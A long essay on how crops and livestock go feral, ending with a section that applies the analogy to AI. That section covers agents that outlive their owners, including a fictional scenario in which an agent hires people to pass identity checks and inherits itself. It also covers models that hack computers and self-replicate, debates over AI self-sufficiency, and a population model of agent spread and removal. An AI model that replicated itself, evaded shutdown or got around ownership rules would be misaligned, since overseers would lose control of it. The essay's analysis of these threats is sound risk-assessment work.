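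The researchers then looked for the closest match to each weed among 4,591 cultivated varieties. In north-east China, 38 weeds matched an old Korean variety, Huk Zo. Twelve Malaysian weeds matched MR 84, which breeders released in 1986. Of 75 weeds from southern China, 27 matched Nanjing11, a variety about 40 years old that farmers had stopped growing about 15 years earlier. To check this, Qiu and colleagues sequenced varieties in Nanjing11's pedigree and found that the weeds were closer to Nanjing11 than to its ancestors. A single variety can therefore give rise to a widespread weed within decades, and the weed can persist after farmers stop growing the variety. But the plants came from badly infested fields, so 27 out of 75 is an unreliable estimate of how much of the region's weedy rice descends from Nanjing11.

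Other lineages are much older. Qiu and colleagues estimate that some weeds separated from their crop ancestors about 2,000 years ago. *Genomic analyses of weedy rice reveal historical connections* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses weedy rice to trace how the crop first reached Europe. The weeds keep more of their ancestors' genetic features than the crop does, because breeders have repeatedly introduced and crossed cultivated varieties.

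Weedy rice often comes from the crop, even where wild rice species grow nearby. *Something old, something new* (2020) finds this in Colombia, where one group of weeds probably descends from local cultivated rice and another arrived from abroad.

### How weedy rice came to shatter again

Nearly all cultivated rice carries a one-letter change in the gene *sh4* that stops the weak layer beneath the grain from forming fully. American weedy rice sheds its grain even though it keeps this domesticated version of *sh4*, according to Gering and colleagues, and its two main groups do so through different parts of the genome. *The Role of Standing Variation in the Evolution of Weedines Traits* (2018) reports the same version of *sh4* in South Asian weeds descended from crops, with two exceptions.

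A shortage of mutations cannot be the reason. Qiu and colleagues assume 6.5 mutations per billion letters of DNA per generation. About a third of the mutations at a given position in *sh4* would restore the original letter, so one copy of the gene in every 460 million would regain it each generation. With 100 plants per square metre and two copies per plant, 230 hectares of rice would produce one restored copy a year on average. A rice-growing district therefore gets several restored copies every year, whereas the herd of 2,000 cattle considered earlier would take thousands of generations to produce any particular mutation.

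More probably, the plants began shedding their grain again through other mutations. Several genes affect how firmly the grain is attached, so many different mutations can loosen it, and one of these is likely to occur before an exact reversal of the original mutation. Harvesting then leaves the shed grain in the soil and removes the rest from the field.

The *sh4* gene may also matter less than researchers first thought. *Sequence polymorphisms in wild, weedy, and cultivated rice* (Zhu, Ellstrand and Lu, 2012) describes wild rice plants that shatter despite having two copies of the supposedly non-shattering version. If that version alone does not stop a plant from shattering, it is less surprising that weedy rice has kept it.

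In Southeast Asia, weedy rice acquired the wild version of *sh4* by crossing with wild rice, and Gering and colleagues attribute at least part of its shattering to that version of the gene. *Porous borders at the wild-crop interface promote weed adaptation in Southeast Asia* (2024) compares the genomes of Thai and Malaysian weeds with those of weeds from temperate regions and concludes that crossing with wild rice helped the Southeast Asian weeds adapt.

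Qiu and colleagues also scanned the genome for regions where weeds differ most from cultivated rice. Only about 2% of these regions in *japonica* weeds, and 8% in *indica* weeds outside South and Southeast Asia, overlapped regions that domestication had changed (*japonica* and *indica* are the two main kinds of Asian rice). This fits the evidence from *sh4*, because weeds that keep the domesticated version of a gene will not differ from the crop there. But the overlap expected by chance depends on how much of the genome the domestication regions cover. The researchers also compared the weeds with all cultivated rice of the same type rather than the varieties they came from, so some of the differences may be older than the weeds, as with the Kauai chickens.

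Weedy rice regained dormancy partly through a region of chromosome 7 that differs from the crop's in both kinds of weed. The region contains *Rc*, a gene that affects both dormancy and the reddish colour of the grain. In *japonica* weeds, one variant of *GD1*, another gene involved in germination, makes up 85% of the copies, compared with 12% in the crop. *The New Is Old* (2021) reports that weedy rice has evolved a new way of timing germination by temperature, which varies with the local climate, rather than simply recovering the wild trait.

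### Feral rye in western North America

Rye was a weed before it was a crop. *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants* (2025) retells the Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov's account, in which rye spread as a weed in fields of wheat and barley, and people began to cultivate it where it outgrew those crops. Becoming a weed again may therefore have required less change in rye than it would in maize.

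North American farmers have had occasional trouble for about a century with volunteer rye, which grows from spilled grain. By the early 1960s, self-sustaining populations were a growing problem on both farmed and uncultivated land in Washington, Oregon, Idaho and California. The weed later spread elsewhere in the western United States and into British Columbia. Ellstrand and colleagues cite a 1989 report that some farmers had given up growing rye for human food because of the weed.

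Botanists first thought feral rye was a cross between cultivated rye and mountain rye, a wild perennial. Burger, Lee and Ellstrand tested this in *Origin and Genetic Structure of Feral Rye in the Western United States* (2006) by comparing 18 feral populations with seven cultivated varieties and four samples of mountain rye. The feral plants were no closer to mountain rye than the cultivated varieties were. They were slightly more like one another than like any cultivated variety, which suggests a shared origin. The study used only 17 genetic markers, so it could have missed a small contribution from mountain rye, but feral rye did not need that contribution to shatter.

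In *Rapid evolutionary divergence of an invasive weed from its crop ancestor*, Burger and Ellstrand (2014) grew feral and cultivated rye side by side in eastern Washington, northern California and southern California to find out which differences were inherited. The feral plants shattered, flowered later, grew shorter and put out more side shoots than the crop. Near the centre of their range, they also produced significantly more seed. Northern populations did poorly in southern California, while southern ones did well at all three sites. The experiment lasted one season, so it could not show how the plants would fare in a bad year.

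Burger, Holt and Ellstrand (2007) report in *Rapid Phenotypic Divergence of Feral Rye from Domesticated Cereal Rye* that these changes took less than 120 years. Ellstrand and colleagues count roughly 60 generations. By the earlier formula, a gene variant that started at 5% would need an advantage of about 10% per generation to reach 95% in that time. That is much more plausible than the 27% that some of the Kauai chickens' variants would have needed.

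Later flowering may have helped the weed by keeping crop pollen away. Rye plants mostly fertilise one another, so a weed beside a rye field receives a lot of crop pollen. If crop plants fertilised a fifth of the weed's seeds, they would replace a tenth of its gene copies in every generation. Without selection, only 35% of the original copies would be left after ten generations (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35). Western farmers also grow less rye than they used to, so the weed now receives less crop pollen. Ellstrand and colleagues suggest that swamping by crop genes explains why so few crops have evolved into lasting weeds. Escaped swarms may similarly prevent Germany's forest bees from adapting.

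Unlike weedy rice, feral rye has hardly any more seed dormancy than its cultivated form. Regaining shattering was evidently more important, since feral rye has spread across several states without a long-lived seed bank.

### A ten-year trial in Britain

Crops that have not regained these traits do badly outside fields. In the longest trial, Crawley, Brown and colleagues (2001) tested whether genetically modified crops would invade the countryside. They sowed modified and conventional lines of oilseed rape, maize, sugar beet and potato together in 12 natural habitats in Britain, four each in Cornwall, Berkshire and Sutherland. They sowed in 1990, 1991 and 1992 and monitored the sites for ten years, counting survivors, looking for seedlings on nearby ground and checking whether the crops came back after natural disturbance.

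In the trials by Crawley and colleagues, no crop increased at any site, and every population shrank after its first year as native perennial plants spread. All the maize had died by the start of the second year, and all the sugar beet died within two years. The genetically modified lines lasted no longer than the conventional ones. Modified oilseed rape seedlings established significantly worse than conventional seedlings in six of 12 comparisons and significantly better in none. But the added genes gave resistance to herbicides or insects, which the researchers did not expect to help a plant in the wild, and they caution that traits such as drought tolerance could have a different effect.

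Domestication cannot be the whole reason for the failures. At the four sites with sugar beet, the researchers also grew its wild relative, sea beet, which survived better than the crop but had also died out by the end of the third year. Sea beet survived elsewhere on open ground at Silwood Park in Berkshire where potted plants had stood in 1992. Short-lived plants often need bare soil to establish seedlings, and perennials soon covered the soil in most of the trial habitats.

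The trial is weaker evidence about maize than it seems. The researchers sowed loose kernels, so the plants avoided the handicap of kernels that stay attached to the cob, and maize is a warm-climate crop that frost kills. It might last longer somewhere hotter, but only until it had to reproduce from its own cobs. The trial also could not test whether crops can evolve into weeds. If a useful mutation occurs once in hundreds of millions of plants, it will appear in the world's rice fields every year but almost never in an experimental plot.

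### Weeds that still need the farm

Weedy rice is no longer bred by people, but it still depends on farming. Farmers plough, flood and fertilise the paddy and clear away most competing plants, which helps the weed as well as the crop. Its seedlings look so much like cultivated rice that people weeding by hand often leave them. Herbicides that kill the weed also kill ordinary rice, so since 2001 seed companies have sold resistant varieties. Resistance is useful to a plant only where people spray, and Qiu and colleagues found mutations in the gene these herbicides target in 52 Latin American weeds, nearly all from Brazil. Breeders use some of the same mutations in resistant varieties, so the weeds probably acquired them by crossing with the crop.

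Ten of the 13 lineages that Ellstrand and colleagues list are mainly weeds of farmland. Artichoke thistle mainly invades unmanaged land, and feral rye and California wild radish grow in both.

City pigeons are the closest parallel to weedy rice among feral animals, because people keep supplying the pigeons' food and keep clearing and flooding the ground that the weed needs. Although people try to eradicate weedy rice and many feed pigeons on purpose, the weed may depend on people just as much. If farmers abandoned a rice-growing district, the weed might die out, as St Kilda's house mice did. Perennial plants would probably crowd it out on most of the land, as they did the crops in Britain, although some might survive in marshes that flood and dry out every year.

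Feral ramie, a perennial fibre plant, spread as farmers gave up growing the crop. *Improving Ramie Fiber* (2026) traces about 91% of the feral plants' distinctive gene variants to cultivated ramie and the rest to wild ramie. Growers harvest ramie for its stems, and its small seeds still disperse easily, so it could spread without first regaining that ability.

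## Whether traits can predict which species will go feral

A grain crop that can't scatter its seed can't live as a weed, so one trait goes a long way towards predicting which crops will go feral. No single trait does the same for animals. People who explain why pigs or goats go feral usually combine diet, breeding rate and defences against predators. Their argument has three premises:

1. Domesticated species differ in what they can eat, how fast they breed and how well they withstand predators.
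2. They already differed in these ways when people released them.
3. These differences explain the outcomes better than the place or the number of releases does.

If all three premises were true, someone who knew only a species' traits could predict whether it would go feral.

### Objections to each premise

These traits differ between breeds as well as between species, so a useful prediction has to name the breed. For example, old strains of turkey can mate unaided but broad-breasted ones cannot, so a single prediction for the species would be wrong about one of them.

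It is harder to show that the differences existed before release, because a species can develop a varied diet as it spreads, and a feral animal may have learned its wariness in the wild. Pet birds in Spain provide better evidence because their origins were set before they escaped. Bomford (2008), in *Risk assessment models for establishment of exotic vertebrates*, cites a study by Carrete and Tella that found wild-caught birds were much more likely than captive-reared ones to establish breeding populations, even though people kept far more captive-reared birds. However, wild-caught birds may also be better at escaping, which would give them more founders.

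The premise about place and release numbers is the weakest. Merino sheep almost never last in the wild on the Australian mainland, but merinos with the same traits multiplied on Santa Cruz Island. On Sable Island, the pigs and goats died out and the horses survived, although pigs and goats breed much faster than horses.

Statistical comparisons also suggest that where a species is introduced, and in what numbers, matters more than its traits. Forsyth, Duncan and colleagues (2004), in *Climatic suitability, life-history traits, introduction effort, and the establishment and spread*, studied 40 mammal species introduced to mainland Australia, of which 23 established themselves. They tested the nine variables known for every species by adding one at a time to a statistical model and keeping those that improved it. Only the area of suitable climate and the introduction effort remained in the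 model.

Traits mattered more after establishment. Among the 23 successful species, those that were small, weaned early and had many young a year occupied larger areas. *High predictability in introduction outcomes* reports similar results for birds in Australia. The 19 species that succeeded had been introduced more often, at more sites and in greater numbers than those that failed. Among the successful species, faster breeders spread further. Bomford, who also worked on the mammal study, later cautioned that it tested too many factors on too few species.

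Even if place and numbers matter more, traits can still be useful for prediction if they improve a forecast that already accounts for both.

### A score for eight species

The table below scores eight species on the three traits, based on the evidence in earlier sections. It is an illustration, not a test, because the outcomes were already known when the species were scored.

An animal gets 2 points for food if it can live on coarse plants or on whatever food is most common, and 1 if it needs better food than that. It gets 2 for breeding if a female usually has more than two young a year, 1 if she has one or two, and 0 if she rarely has more than one. It gets 2 for defence if adults can fight off most predators, 1 if they can often get out of reach, and 0 if they can do neither.

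| Species | Food | Breeding | Defence | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Widely feral |
| Cat | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Widely feral |
| Goat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Widely feral |
| Donkey | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | Widely feral |
| Camel | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | Feral only in some places |
| Chicken | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Feral only in some places |
| Cattle | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | Feral only in some places |
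| Sheep | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Feral only in some places |

Pigs and cats score highest and sheep lowest, which matches their feral records. The score fails in the middle, where camels and chickens tie with goats and donkeys. Camels may have had too few chances to go feral in North America, where people released far fewer than the thousands they released in Australia. Chickens get the maximum score for breeding, but a hen's nest lies on or near the ground for about a month, and the defence score covers only adults. Subtracting a point for vulnerable nests would correct the chicken's total, but the only reason to do so is that we already know how chickens have fared.

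The choice of weights causes the same difficulty. If food counts double, the four widely feral species score six or more, and all the others except the camel score five or less. If defence counts double instead, cattle tie with goats, and if breeding counts double, chickens overtake both goats and donkeys. With only eight species, weights that fit are easy to find. A random ranking would have a 1 in 70 chance of putting the four widely feral species on top, but such a match would be impressive only if someone had fixed the scores before looking up the outcomes.

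The score also doesn't account for where the animals live. On an island without predators, defence should not count. With defence left out, sheep tie with donkeys at two points and beat cattle, which have one. That fits the success of sheep on Santa Cruz Island and St Kilda much better than their last place in the full score, so a useful score would need a separate version for each kind of environment.

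### Breeding rate and brain size

Larger comparisons disagree about breeding rate. Capellini and colleagues found that larger litters helped mammals to establish themselves. *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* (Sol, Bacher and colleagues, 2008) found no detectable effect of the number of young born each year. Bomford cites a review by Hayes and Barry of 24 studies of six animal groups, which also found no consistent effect of diet, body size, lifespan or offspring per year. Only a matching climate or habitat, success elsewhere, and propagule pressure (how many animals are released and how often) consistently predicted establishment.

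Diet and breeding rate may still matter despite these results. Bomford points out that many of the studies were too small to detect anything but a large, consistent effect. Some traits do seem to matter in particular groups. For example, all 16 introduced bird species that always migrate in their native range failed to establish in New Zealand. That result does little to help predict which livestock will go feral, because livestock do not migrate on their own.

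Sol and colleagues tested the idea that a large brain helps animals cope with unfamiliar places by letting them learn to use new foods and avoid new predators. They collected records of attempts to introduce 66 mammal species, and 343 of the 446 attempts they analysed succeeded. Large animals have large brains, so the researchers compared each species' brain with the size expected for its body weight within its order, judging rodents, for example, against other rodents.

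Relative brain size predicted success, but body weight and absolute brain size did not. The effect persisted after the researchers allowed for the number of animals released, the range of habitats each species uses, and how closely the species are related. Sol, Duncan and colleagues (2005), in *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments*, had already found the same pattern in more than 600 introductions of birds. Finding it in two separate groups makes a coincidence less likely, but does not show that learning was the reason, because another trait that goes along with a large brain could be responsible.

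Domesticated animals complicate the result because their brains are smaller than their wild ancestors'. Sol and colleagues recorded whether each brain came from a domestic or a wild animal and accounted for this in their models. Their result therefore concerns differences between species and does not measure any disadvantage caused by domestication. A trend across 66 species is also weak evidence about any single pair, such as goats and sheep.

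### Living close to people

The broadest comparison is Jeschke and Strayer's *Determinants of vertebrate invasion success in Europe and North America* (2006), which covers all 2,362 species of freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent. Most earlier studies began with the species that people had introduced, but Jeschke and Strayer also examined which species people introduced, which of those established themselves, and which spread.

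Jeschke and Strayer tested 20 factors at each of the three steps. These were propagule pressure, human affiliation (being a domesticate, pet or commensal), whether people hunted the species, and 17 factors describing its population, range, diet, body size and life history. Propagule pressure and human affiliation were the two strongest predictors across all three groups of animals and all three steps. Affiliation still predicted success after they allowed for the other factors, so it seems to do more than increase the number of animals released.

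People were much more likely to introduce game species than other species, but game species tended to be less likely to establish themselves and spread. A study that looked only at which species now live abroad would combine these two effects.

Human affiliation cannot explain why some domesticated species go feral and others do not, because all of them, including goats and sheep, are human affiliates. The category also includes house mice and other commensals that were never domesticated, so the result might be due more to them than to livestock. The wild ancestors of donkeys, dromedaries and chickens lived outside both continents, so the data are a poor guide to those species.

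The reason for the effect is also uncertain. Affiliates may succeed because they tolerate disturbed land, which people have created nearly everywhere they settled. But some of the populations may depend on people for food, and counting them would overstate how well affiliates survive without people.

### Matching climates

Government agencies need forecasts to decide which animals people may import. Bomford's models for Australia require only a few facts about each species. A computer program compares 16 measures of temperature and rainfall from weather stations in the species' overseas range with conditions across Australia. It then gives the species a climate score from 1 to 6, which is higher when the match is closer and covers more of the country.

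The simpler model then adds as many as 4 points if the species has established itself elsewhere outside its native range, up to 2 for a large overseas range and 1 for being a mammal. A total of 5 or less means a low risk of establishment, 6–8 moderate, 9–10 serious and 11–13 extreme. Across Bomford's models, which also cover reptiles, amphibians and fish, at most 6% of introduced species with a low rank had established themselves, compared with at least 82% of those with an extreme rank. Bomford built the models from these same species, so the percentages may overstate how well the models would forecast new introductions.

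The table gives Bomford's scores for five domesticated species that live feral in Australia. The last column removes the points for having established elsewhere.

| Species | Climate | Established elsewhere | Range size | Mammal | Total | Risk | Total without "elsewhere" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goat | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 11 | Extreme | 7 |
| Cattle | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 10 | Serious | 6 |
| Water buffalo | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 10 | Serious | 6 |
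| Banteng | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 | Moderate | 4 |
| Dromedary | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Low | 4 |

The ranking fails most clearly for the dromedary, which ranks low but roams much of inland Australia. It had no feral population overseas, which would have earned it points, and its overseas range matched little of Australia's climate. The rules for domesticated species may be part of the problem. Under them, assessors use the feral range if there is one, and otherwise the range of the wild ancestor or of herds that live outdoors with little care. These ranges may not include all the climates in which the animal could live.

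The method is partly circular for species that do have a feral range. Goats score highly because they have gone feral in other countries, which is what we are trying to explain. Without those points, goats, cattle and buffalo fall to moderate risk and banteng to low. This is a problem for anyone looking for the cause, but not for an agency deciding on imports, which only needs to know that an animal has caused trouble before.

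The method can also overestimate risk, as the example of sheep shows. Under the same rules, sheep would probably score the full four points because of their feral flocks on New Zealand's main islands. With the same climate score as cattle, they would total nine or ten, a serious risk, yet feral sheep are almost unknown on the Australian mainland.

Bomford's longer model adds one point each for a broad diet, living in habitats that people have disturbed, and not always migrating. All five animals in the table get all three points, so the extra traits raise the dromedary to moderate risk but don't help distinguish the five species.

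### Releases that nobody recorded

Failed attempts are easier to miss than successful ones, which can bias any comparison between them. Sol and colleagues sensibly left out attempts with an uncertain outcome or an unknown number of animals, but this may have removed more failures than successes. In their data, 77% of attempts succeeded. If people recorded every success but only one failure in four, the true success rate would be about 45%.

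Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, found that about half of introduced species established themselves and about half of those spread, so roughly one in four did both. An older rule of thumb, that one in ten succeeds at each step, would give one in a hundred. Unrecorded failed introductions could account for some of the gap.

Missing records distort comparisons most when they are more common for some species than for others. Suppose people release two species 100 times each, and 20 releases of each succeed. If they record every success but only a tenth of the failures for one species and half for the other, the apparent success rates are 71% and 33%. Settlers probably took more trouble to record the loss of a valuable ram than the loss of a ship's cat, so cats may look better at going feral than they are.

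People also released useful animals more often, which makes those species look more capable. The chance that at least one of n separate releases succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance that any one of them does. A species with a 5% chance per release has a 95% chance of going feral somewhere after 60 releases. A species with a 30% chance per release has only a 66% chance after three. The first species would look like the better coloniser, although each of its releases was much more likely to fail. This may be why llamas and camels have gone feral in so few places, but it is a poor explanation for sheep.

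### Time since domestication

The domestication dates that Gering and colleagues compiled do not support the expectation that animals people have bred for longer are worse at living wild. Goats and sheep have the same date, as do pigs and cattle. People domesticated cats (about 9,500 years ago) and donkeys (5,500) later than sheep and cattle, but earlier than chickens (4,000) and dromedaries (3,000).

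Pairing each widely feral species with each of the others gives 16 comparisons. The widely feral species was domesticated earlier in nine, later in five, and two are ties. This slight tendency is the opposite of the expected one, and with so few species it could easily be chance.

Still, this evidence does not show that time since domestication predicts nothing. Gering and colleagues list only domesticates that they count as having gone feral, so the list cannot show whether those that failed to go feral were domesticated earlier or later than the rest. Some of the dates are also very uncertain, with the one for rabbits ranging from 1,300 to 17,000 years.

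A species' date of domestication is a poor measure of how much breeding has changed the animals that people release. Sheep, for example, had lived with people for thousands of years before breeders produced the modern Merino. The strength and aim of selection probably matter more than its duration, but Gering and colleagues note that few studies have accounted for differences in how and why people bred the animals.

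They also found few studies that compare feral populations or species with one another. A useful study would score each breed's traits before looking up its fate. It would also compare species that people released in the same place at about the same time, so that climate and predators were the same. Port Essington in 1849 and Sable Island in 1760 are such cases. Old station records and ships' logs may contain others, including some in which every animal died.

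## What escaped AI systems would need from human infrastructure

Several researchers have used the word "feral" for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that might keep running, and perhaps copying themselves, after people lost control of them. Instead of food and water, AI systems need computers and electricity, nearly all of which people supply. As with feral animals, it matters whether such a population could last without people or only near them.

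In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks likened dangerous AI systems to an invasive species. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in a paper whose abstract appears in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). They compare AI development to domestication, because developers decide which systems to keep and can favour obedient ones. But they agree that very capable systems that "go feral" and reproduce without supervision could pose a grave danger.

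In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, published by Human Progress, Boudry treats human control over reproduction as the mark of domestication, so he counts house cats as only partly domesticated. By his standard, an AI system that copied itself without permission would be feral even if it could not keep running for a day without people.

### Agents that outlive their owners

An AI agent is a program that can take actions such as placing orders or running other software. Most are built around a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) consider agents that run on a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of computers maintain so that no single operator can alter it. Such an agent can hold its own digital wallet, earn money by trading, and pay for the computing it uses.

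If the owner dies or loses the wallet's keys, the agent goes on trading. Nobody monitors or corrects it any longer, and new models, stored memories and market pressure gradually change its behaviour. Hu and Fangting call such agents "feralized" because they keep their abilities but lose the owner's constraints. Hu and Fangting's real-life precedent is Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents issue digital tokens to raise money and create successor agents. Some survived market pressure and others died out.

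The rest is speculative design, which uses invented objects to explore possible futures. Hu and Fangting wrote a fictional technical standard, dated 20 February 2035, that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. They then played both the defenders and the attackers of this rule, with help from language models. In the last round, an agent hires people to pass identity checks for it, invents an owner and in effect inherits itself. The exercise is good for finding loopholes in such a rule, but it is not evidence that ownerless agents can last.

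Hu and Fangting support the comparison by claiming that "every domesticated species has produced a feral shadow", since escape is a statistical certainty wherever people keep animals. They cite Gering and colleagues, who make neither claim and list only domesticates that they count as having gone feral. Guinea pigs have no known feral population, llamas failed to establish one in Australia or New Zealand, and maize probably could not go feral. The review's closest figure is that researchers have found genes from 23 of the 25 most important crops in wild plants, but a wild plant with a few crop genes is not a feral crop.

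Escape also does not guarantee establishment. Sheep often escape in Australia but almost never form a lasting flock. Some feral populations begin with deliberate releases, not by accident as Hu and Fangting suggest. Thomas Austin released his rabbits on purpose, and camel owners turned their animals loose. Hu and Fangting add that a single ownerless agent that nobody could shut down would make the category real. Such an agent would create a legal problem, but it would not be a self-sustaining population.

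Hu and Fangting also point out that governments can eradicate feral animals as a last resort, while nobody can delete an agent from a blockchain. But the agent runs only while people keep the blockchain's computers on, sell it computing and buy what it offers. Hu and Fangting expect control to move to these suppliers, who could freeze its money or refuse it service. An agent that runs out of money stops, but like a dormant seed, it can start again decades later if anyone pays into its wallet.

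### Whether AI could live without people

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed a much stricter test of independence. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The house mice of St Kilda faced a similar test when the islanders were evacuated, although people still lived elsewhere.

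A language model is stored as files, which are easy to copy, but running it takes specialised chips, buildings to house them and a steady supply of power. Without people, robots would have to maintain and eventually replace all of these. At first the AI systems could multiply by making their software more efficient, which would let them run more copies on the same chips. To grow further, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. They would also have to cope with shortages, pollution and solar storms.

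Being able to run power stations would not be enough to make AI systems self-sufficient, because if people had kept running the stations themselves, the systems might have no robots in place to do the work. Cotra sees this as a strength of her definition, because she expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of becoming able to. She thinks a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

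Cotra and Lee debated this forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (*Asterisk*, 2026). Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen.

Lee's main reason is that machines spread more slowly than software. Six years earlier he had reported on pavement delivery robots that seemed about to appear everywhere, but they are still far from common. Driverless taxis now work, but building enough of them will take years. He thinks humanoid robots are much further behind, because their hands lack the touch and precision of human hands and their parts wear out quickly. He expects that producing 100 million to a billion cheap, durable robots will take 10 to 20 years after a good prototype exists.

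Cotra thinks software holds humanoid robots back more than their bodies do, so better AI could soon make them useful. Factories already produce thousands or tens of thousands a year. She also thinks an AI population of reasonable size would need only millions of robots.

The number of robots needed matters a great deal. Suppose factories make 10,000 this year and double their output every year. The total made after n years is

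10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

or about 10 million after ten years, which would be enough by Cotra's estimate. Reaching Lee's 100 million would take 14 years, and a billion would take 17. These totals also assume that no robot wears out. If robots lasted only a week, an output of 10 million a year would keep fewer than 200,000 of them working. Like animals, robots can be produced quickly and still be few if they do not survive long.

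Lee also doubts that AI systems would have all the knowledge they needed. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact. Much of the knowledge is tacit, such as which settings prevent a fault on one machine. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these tasks because automating them is profitable, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

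The interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out that the profit motive is weaker for the thousands of small industries that supply the chip factories. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many of these tasks at once, much as language models learned to write both essays and code through the same broad training. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest. If the rest included even one essential task that only people can do, an escaped AI population would die out without them, as maize would because it cannot scatter its seed. People would also be needed in many places, such as a particular mine in Chile.

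Cotra considers the possibility that very advanced AI could avoid these problems by designing microscopic machines, perhaps partly biological, that copy themselves. Lee thinks such technology could take decades to develop. The debate includes no way to measure how likely this route is, which makes Cotra's forecast harder to check.

Cotra and Lee agree more about the present. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee did not dispute it. She wants researchers to count them and track how the number falls. Both would watch how fast humanoid robots improve and multiply, and Lee would look especially at their cost and how easily people can repair them.

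A later post in Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, defines a weaker milestone called adequacy, the first point at which machines could produce anything at all in an industry without people. By this measure farming still depends entirely on people, because tractors would stand idle if nobody worked on the land. Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy before chip and power production. An adequate industry may still not be self-sufficient. If it made only one new chip for every two that wore out, its AI population would shrink, as the bee population in German forests would without swarms from hives.

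### Running on other people's computers

An escaped AI system would need far less to keep running while the human economy still worked than if it had stopped. It could rent computers with money it had earned, or use stolen ones, and people would go on generating the power and making the chips. The essay *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* counts agents as self-sustaining once they earn more than they spend. By that standard, city pigeons are self-sustaining because they take in more energy than they burn. Both the agents and the pigeons are commensal, the term used for animals that live off what people provide.

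Evaluations up to late 2026 show that some language models can break into a vulnerable computer and install a working copy of themselves, which then does the same to other computers (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). However, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (*SOCK*, 2025) found significant obstacles to lasting replication in the models they tested.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, treat such results as a reason to regulate immediately. They had earlier distinguished a "breeder" scenario, in which people control which AI systems reproduce, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection acts without human control. They argue that self-copying could lead from the first scenario to the second. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, considers computer viruses the closest existing parallel to feral AI. Viruses and the people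 who defend against them have competed for decades without a catastrophe. This is somewhat reassuring, but the viruses Boudry has in mind have relied largely on human programmers for new techniques, and capable agents might not.

Rana and Singh (2026) object in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

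### A growth equation for AI agents

One possible threshold comes from ecology. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, adapt the growth sum for animals to agents that cooperate to obtain more computers. (Erin Crawley is not the Crawley of the British crop trial.) They count active "units", each with its own model, tools and budget. A copied file does not count until it runs and can help to add more units. Their equation is

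rate of change of N = N × (κp(N) − μ) ÷ τ

where:

- N is the number of units.
- τ is the average time that one attempt to add units takes.
- p(N) is the chance that a joint attempt by N units succeeds.
- κ is the average number of units added per existing unit after a success.
- μ is the share of units lost during each attempt, for example because their money runs out or someone shuts them down.

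The population grows when κp(N) exceeds μ. If κ is 2 and μ is 0.2, the chance of success, p(N), must exceed 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.1. At 0.15, the population grows by an average of 10% per attempt (2 × 0.15 − 0.2 = 0.1), and at 0.05 it shrinks by 10%.

If each unit worked alone, its chance of success would not depend on how many others there were, so large and small groups would grow or shrink at the same rate. Crawley and Tanaka assume instead that units share discoveries and divide the work, which raises the chance of success:

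p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N ÷ N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate of a tested group of N₀ units, and β measures how much extra units help. The result is a strong Allee effect whose threshold is the critical number of units.

In their illustration, a group of 16 units succeeds 10% of the time and β is 0.035, so each doubling of the group cuts its chance of failure by about 2.4%. The table uses these values and keeps κ at 2. The row for a loss of 0.4 matches their example.

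| Share of units lost per attempt (μ) | Success rate needed | Critical number of units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 16 |
| 0.3 | 15% | 82 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 463 |
| 0.6 | 30% | about 21,000 |

Tripling the losses raises the critical size more than a thousandfold, so finding and removing units quickly would be very effective. The critical size is also very sensitive to β. At a loss of 0.4, doubling β lowers it from 463 to 86, and halving β raises it to about 13,400.

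Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy model and do not claim that any current AI population is near such a threshold. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but it has published results on cybersecurity-related tasks only for groups of up to 16. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend that companies increase group sizes gradually in controlled tests and re-estimate the critical size for every new model.

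The model depends on several assumptions:

- A successful attempt adds units in proportion to the size of the group, and available computers never run short.
- The share of units lost stays the same as the group grows, although a larger group might be easier to detect.
- The mix of models, tools and budgets does not change.
- Useful work rises in proportion to the number of units, so coordination never becomes a bottleneck.
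- Finding a way to add units is like searching a branching tree. Each further level multiplies the work and solves the same fraction of the cases still unsolved.
- κ is greater than μ. Otherwise the population could not grow even if every attempt succeeded.

The first two assumptions allow unlimited growth, which no animal population sustains, not even the cattle of Amsterdam Island. Crawley and Tanaka note that κ and μ could vary with population size in a fuller model.

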